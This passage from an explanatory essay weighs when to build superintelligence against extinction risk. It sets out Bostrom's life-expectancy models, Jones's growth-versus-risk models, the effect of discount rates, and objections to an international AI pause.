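The break-even leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom included them in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), about what is lost by delaying technology. Each year of delay means one less year of a much larger and happier civilisation, but extinction would lose all of those years. Bostrom later summarised the essay as showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

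If a good future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or ten million years of delay. A ten-year delay would make up for the lost time if it cut the risk by one part in 100 million. This assumes that future people count as much as present ones, that later years count as much as earlier ones, and that the delay doesn't itself make a good future less likely.

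In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that this kind of argument implies governments should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They say no democratic government could adopt that policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Bostrom's model for existing people

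In his 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left to live. He assumes superintelligence could permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to build it now or never, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That allows a risk of up to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

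When people can also choose the date, they can wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Let *p* be the initial risk, *s* the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m* and *n* the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. The best wait is

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *s*) / (*m* − *n*)],

or no wait at all if this is negative. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 2% a year, because waiting achieves too little. It is about eight months if the risk falls by 10% a year and two and a half years if it falls by 50%. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the best wait is only about 15 months, because the work is soon done. Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes moderately slow progress.

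Bostrom's assumption about death rates makes waiting look much worse than it is. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That is more than three times the actual death rate, because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. The simplification is harmless when comparing now with never, but it matters a great deal when comparing now with ten years from now. The table shows the results of Bostrom's formula with each death rate, assuming that the risk falls by 10% a year.

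| Initial risk | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The 20-year figure is too high, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged. But at a 20% initial risk, the correction changes the wait from a few months to about the length of Plan A's.

In Bostrom's more realistic models, the speed of safety research varies. Researchers probably learn fastest just after the first AGI exists, when they can test the real system and use its help, and then run out of easy improvements. Bostrom therefore suggests developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Plan A also puts its longest pause just below superintelligence, though it slows progress before that point too.

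The best date also differs between people. Someone with a 50% chance of dying within ten years would need a ten-year wait to cut the risk by up to 50 percentage points, while a healthy 20-year-old would need a cut of less than one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the sick and the poor favours an earlier date, but says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Jones's models of growth and extinction

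In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones starts with gains in wealth instead of longer life. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. He then asks how many years of this people should accept.

A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and get less satisfaction from extra money. If AI progress brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of death, people should stop it when the multiple reaches ten, the ratio of growth to risk. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value.

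| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (money loses value slowly) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 (money loses value quickly) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should not use the AI at all in any of these cases. At a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth barely changes the answer, because the satisfaction that consumption can bring has an upper limit.

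Longer lives change the result because they are the same kind of good that extinction would destroy. Jones told Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, that if AI halved death rates, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% to 25% or more. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medical advances than on wealth, and it is far weaker if AI short of superintelligence can provide most of those advances.

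The simple model assumes that AI never becomes safer while people wait, so its results indicate how much risk is worth taking but not how long to delay. Spending money might also reduce the risk without delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases Jones models, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. But some safety research may take time regardless of funding.

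### How much an outcome in 2046 should count

A discount rate reduces the weight of an outcome by a fixed percentage for each year until it happens. The last column below applies three rates to Bostrom's choice between building superintelligence now and never building it.

| Discount rate | Weight of an outcome 20 years away | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 97% |
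| 1.5% | 74% | 61% |
| 3% | 55% | 44% |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for only about 33 undiscounted years, while the ordinary 40 years counts for 18. Discounting therefore shrinks the gain from success much more than the loss from dying soon, so it usually favours a longer wait. In the example with a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% rate lengthens Bostrom's best wait from eight months to more than two and a half years. Discounting favours a shorter wait if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

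Discounting has an even greater effect on the argument from future generations. At a 3% annual discount rate, an endless future at today's standard of living is worth only about 33 years at that standard, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point no longer justifies anything close to ten million years of delay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that with a positive discount rate, faster growth now can outweigh even certain human extinction later.

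Whether that is acceptable depends on the reason for discounting. Economists often discount future money because people will probably be richer and need it less, but being richer doesn't make their deaths matter less. People may also die before they can enjoy a benefit, but Bostrom's model already includes death rates, so discounting for that risk would count it twice. The remaining reason is a pure preference for having good things sooner. People can reasonably apply that preference to their own lives, but it is much harder to justify to someone who will be twenty in 2046.

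### Objections to waiting

A country that stops alone may let a rival take the lead. Plan A would address this with a deal that both sides can verify, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that China would sign one. It estimates that America leads in AI models by perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, so China may not think it needs such an invasive agreement. The deal also has no set procedure for resolving disputes, though governments that could cripple each other's economies would probably want firmer rules. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that learns on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two countries' leaders bargain and shout until they agree.

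Kokotajlo replied that open research backed by mutual deterrence would be better than the present situation, even if countries handled their disputes imperfectly. He also said that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

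Enforcing a pause has its own dangers. Under Plan A, governments could physically monitor most use of AI, at a time when nearly all business and politics would depend on it. Kokotajlo thinks the alternatives would give governments and companies even more unchecked power. Bostrom worries that enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, or that a temporary pause could become permanent and the benefits would never come.

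The loss of medical progress is a strong objection to a complete halt but a weaker one to Plan A, whose expert-level AIs would work on medicine during the pause. Alexander hopes for a cure for cancer by 2035. If these AIs ended most deaths by then, five years before superintelligence, about 4% of people would die because of the delay instead of 7%. Bostrom is less hopeful that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, given the usual delays in testing and distributing new treatments.

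Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. In the discussion Patel hosted, the argument was, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Bostrom gives two reasons to take this seriously. Researchers may learn much more from a pause once they have a nearly finished system to study. If an early pause seems pointless, people may also refuse a later one that would have helped.

According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their most advanced algorithms now, until security and alignment are ready. If superintelligence could arrive within a year, there may be no time to wait for better understanding, and weak security would make a later pause harder.

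Suppose the public will support only one pause. To use invented figures, a pause now would cut the risk by 1 point, and a pause just before superintelligence would cut it by 4. If there is a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives before anyone calls the later pause, waiting still cuts the risk by 2.7 points on average, so Erdil is right to save the pause. If that chance is four in five, waiting cuts the risk by only 0.8 points on average, and pausing now is better. Either way, governments can start now on developing the monitoring equipment that a later pause would need.

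Companies could also come out of a pause moving faster than before. Kokotajlo estimates that if a deal collapsed, they might restart with 10 or even 100 times the computing power they would otherwise have had. Plan A proposes to prevent this by putting the new chips where rivals could destroy them. For example, the United States would build data centres in Mongolia and China would build them in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

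*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this catch-up effect. If computing power doesn't grow, a pause that teaches researchers nothing only prolongs their exposure to a dangerous system. If it does grow, the company passes through the later stages faster after the pause. An early pause can then lower the total risk, provided that risk rises no more than in proportion to speed. In the paper's example, a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the total risk, so the late pause that Bostrom favours is worth its added danger only if researchers learn a great deal from it.
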